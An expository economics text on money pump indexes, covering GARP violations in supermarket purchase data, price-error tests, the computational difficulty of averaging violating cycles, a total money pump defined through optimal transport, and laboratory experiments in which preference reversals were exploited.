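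The 6% figure is an average over the cycles that violate GARP, not the share of their food budgets that households wasted. A household with one bad pair of periods can have the same index as a household with a hundred. Lanier and colleagues show that the average can even rise when a shopper becomes more consistent. In their example, four cycles earn the arbitrageur $2, $1, $2 and $1, for an average of $1.50. A slight change to one purchase removes the two $1 cycles and raises the average to $2.

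### Errors in the prices

Some of these violations may not be real. The researchers used shelf prices, but about 14% of transactions took place at other prices, mainly because of coupons. Echenique and colleagues tested whether errors in the recorded prices could account for the profits. If a consumer satisfies cyclical monotonicity at the true prices, the profit at those prices is zero or negative, so the recorded profit can be no larger than the part due to error. They used the coupons to estimate a typical error of about 1.1 cents per unit, and found that errors of that size could explain all the recorded profits.

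They concluded that the data do not reject rationality. This is a weak result, because the test treats the true part of the sum as zero even when it is well below zero, which makes real violations hard to detect. Even with errors a fifth as large, the test rejected only about 5% of the violations. The test also assumes that a dollar was worth the same to a household in every period. That seems reasonable for groceries, and if it were false, the test would probably reject too often.

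Passing GARP would not have been strong evidence of sensible choice either. Echenique and colleagues simulated households that divided their actual budgets among the goods at random, and only three or four of the 494 violated GARP. Random spending across hundreds of brands probably averages out, so the simulated baskets differ mainly in size. Real households were far less consistent than these random ones, which suggests that GARP is a poor test of whether someone is choosing sensibly.

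### Too many cycles to count

Twenty-six periods form about 4.4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles. The Bellman–Ford algorithm does not help, because an average depends on every violating cycle. Echenique and colleagues checked only the 95,225 cycles of two, three or four periods.

Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues proved in a 2013 comment on the paper, published under the same title, that computing the exact mean or median is NP-hard. This means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the number of periods grows. They suggested using the smallest and largest values instead, which a computer can find quickly. These average 3.4% and 9.4% for the supermarket households.

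*Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) estimates the mean by sampling. The method puts the periods in a random order and turns every run of two or more neighboring periods into a cycle by joining its end to its start, so 3→1→2 becomes 3→1→2→3. It also treats every pair of periods that aren't neighbors as a cycle. With 26 periods, each ordering gives 625 cycles, and the method keeps those that violate GARP.

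Short cycles turn up too often in such a sample, so Kader gives them less weight. In a three-period example, the violating cycles are two pairs with indexes of 25% and 12.5%, and a cycle of all three periods with an index of 20%. Each pair appears in all six possible orderings, but the longer cycle appears in only three. Averaging every appearance equally would give 19%. Counting each appearance of the longer cycle twice gives the correct mean, 19.2%.

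On the supermarket data, this method took seconds and gave an average of 6.07%, compared with 6.10% from the short cycles alone. The medians were 5.87% and 5.92%. Leaving out the longer cycles therefore seems to have made little difference.

I would treat that as good evidence rather than proof. Any particular cycle of five periods appears in only one ordering in 71,760, and Kader sampled about 1,200 orderings for a typical household. Kader checked the estimates by resampling the same orderings, which cannot reveal a cycle that none of them contained. Kader reports that the estimates were exactly right for the 75 households whose smallest and largest values coincide, but any average would be right for such a household because all its violating cycles have the same index.

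### The most an arbitrageur could take

Lanier and colleagues replace the average with a different question, which is how much the arbitrageur could make in total if she traded as profitably as possible. They call this amount the total money pump. It can exceed the profit from the best single cycle. In one of their examples, a consumer buys one unit of a different good in each of four periods, always for $4:

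| Period | Price of good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 | Good 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **4** | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | **4** | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | **4** | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 2 | **4** |

The most profitable cycle that violates GARP uses periods 1 and 4. The arbitrageur buys the goods for $1 and $2, sells them for $4 each, and makes $5. But she makes more by pairing period 1 with period 2 and period 3 with period 4, which earns $4 from each pair, or $8 in all.

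Finding her best strategy is a problem in optimal transport, the mathematics of moving things from one set of places to another as cheaply as possible. Here baskets are moved to periods, and sending basket x to period t costs p^t·x. The total money pump is what the consumer paid minus the cost of the cheapest assignment of baskets to periods. With 26 periods there are about 4 × 10²⁶ assignments, but standard methods find the cheapest without listing them all.

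Lanier and colleagues' main theorem is that the arbitrageur's profit always equals the least total waste that a utility function measured in dollars can assign to the consumer's purchases. If the first fruit shopper's two baskets are worth the same, the shopper wasted $3 in each period by buying the more expensive one. If (4, 1) is worth $3 more, the first purchase wasted nothing, but the second wasted $6. No choice of values brings the total waste below $6, which is also the arbitrageur's profit. In general, both amounts also equal the least that a consumer with a single utility function for all periods must have overspent, if the consumer could move money freely between periods.

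By this measure, the shopper who became richer wasted $4, even though the purchases satisfied GARP. The paper therefore also defines a constrained total money pump, in which the arbitrageur is not allowed to lose money in any period. This measure is zero exactly when GARP holds, so it is $0 for the shopper who became richer. It is still $6 for the one who bought mostly the expensive fruit.

Lanier and colleagues prove that the total money pump per period approaches a fixed number as the record gets longer, if prices and purchases keep the same overall pattern. The proof does not show how large that number is for real shoppers.

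Nobody was observed losing any of these sums. Echenique and colleagues call their arbitrageur "a fictional character." She would have to predict what a household was going to buy, get the goods at shop prices, and persuade the household to buy from her. It is more realistic to interpret the sums as overspending, because a household could have bought the same baskets in a cheaper order. But the cheaper order would have no drawback only if the household did not care when it got each basket. For example, a family that swapped its July and January groceries might pay less but get its ice cream in winter.

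### Running a money pump on real people

A few researchers have put people through the trades themselves. They used preference reversals, in which a person chooses one bet but sets a higher price on the other. The usual pair is a safe bet, with a high chance of a modest prize, and a risky bet, with a low chance of a large prize. *Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) reviews the experiments that began with the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic in 1971. When their subjects played for real payoffs, they chose the safe bet but set a higher selling price on the risky one in 32% of responses, and showed the opposite reversal in only 5%.

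In a transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, Lichtenstein confronts a student with his answers about two bets. The risky bet gave him 11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600 points and otherwise lost him 150. The safe bet gave him 35 chances in 36 of winning 400 points and otherwise lost him 100. On average, each was worth about 385 points. He had chosen the safe bet all three times, but he priced it at 400 and the risky bet at 550.

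Lichtenstein sold him the risky bet for 550 points, swapped it for the safe bet, and then bought the safe bet back for 401. He noticed at once that he was losing. He now had no bet, and she was 149 points ahead. She pointed out that she could repeat the trades indefinitely.

He still found it hard to change his answers. To make them consistent, he would have had to lower the price of the risky bet to 399 or less, which he said would be "just to make myself look rational," or choose the risky bet, which he did not want. The interview ended without a new set of answers. He understood the argument, but it did not show which of his judgments was wrong.

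*Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) describes an experiment that Chu and Chu (1990) reported in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*. Subjects whose choices and prices were inconsistent had to go through a cycle of trades that cost them real money. These subjects quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit, and continued to do so with new pairs of bets.

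In 2003, Cherry, Crocker and Shogren found that the lesson from money pumps carried over to imaginary choices, where subjects could not lose anything. These choices included lotteries over experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. Subjects became consistent mainly by lowering their prices for the risky bet, the change that Lichtenstein's student had resisted. Cherry and Shogren reported in 2007 that explaining money pumps with hypothetical examples had a similar effect, without any real losses.

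These results show that people can learn to avoid a money pump when someone runs one on them. Loomes and colleagues doubt that people learn this in ordinary markets. Chu and Chu's subjects lost money within minutes of giving inconsistent answers and could see why. Outside the laboratory, such obvious pumps occur mostly in confidence tricks, and people probably protect themselves with simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers, rather than by making their preferences consistent. A grocery shopper gets even less feedback, since a receipt does not show what the same basket would have cost last month.

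Cox and Grether found in 1996 that reversals also declined in repeated auctions where nobody ran a money pump, but Loomes and colleagues suggest that the subjects in that study may have been copying earlier market prices. In the type of auction Cox and Grether used, the market price was lower than most sellers' asking prices, so copying it would push those prices down. This would most affect the risky bet, for which a wide range of prices seems reasonable. Reversals could then become rarer without anyone's preferences becoming more consistent. When Loomes and colleagues ran repeated markets designed to control for this, the gap between buying and selling prices shrank, but preference reversals did not decline.
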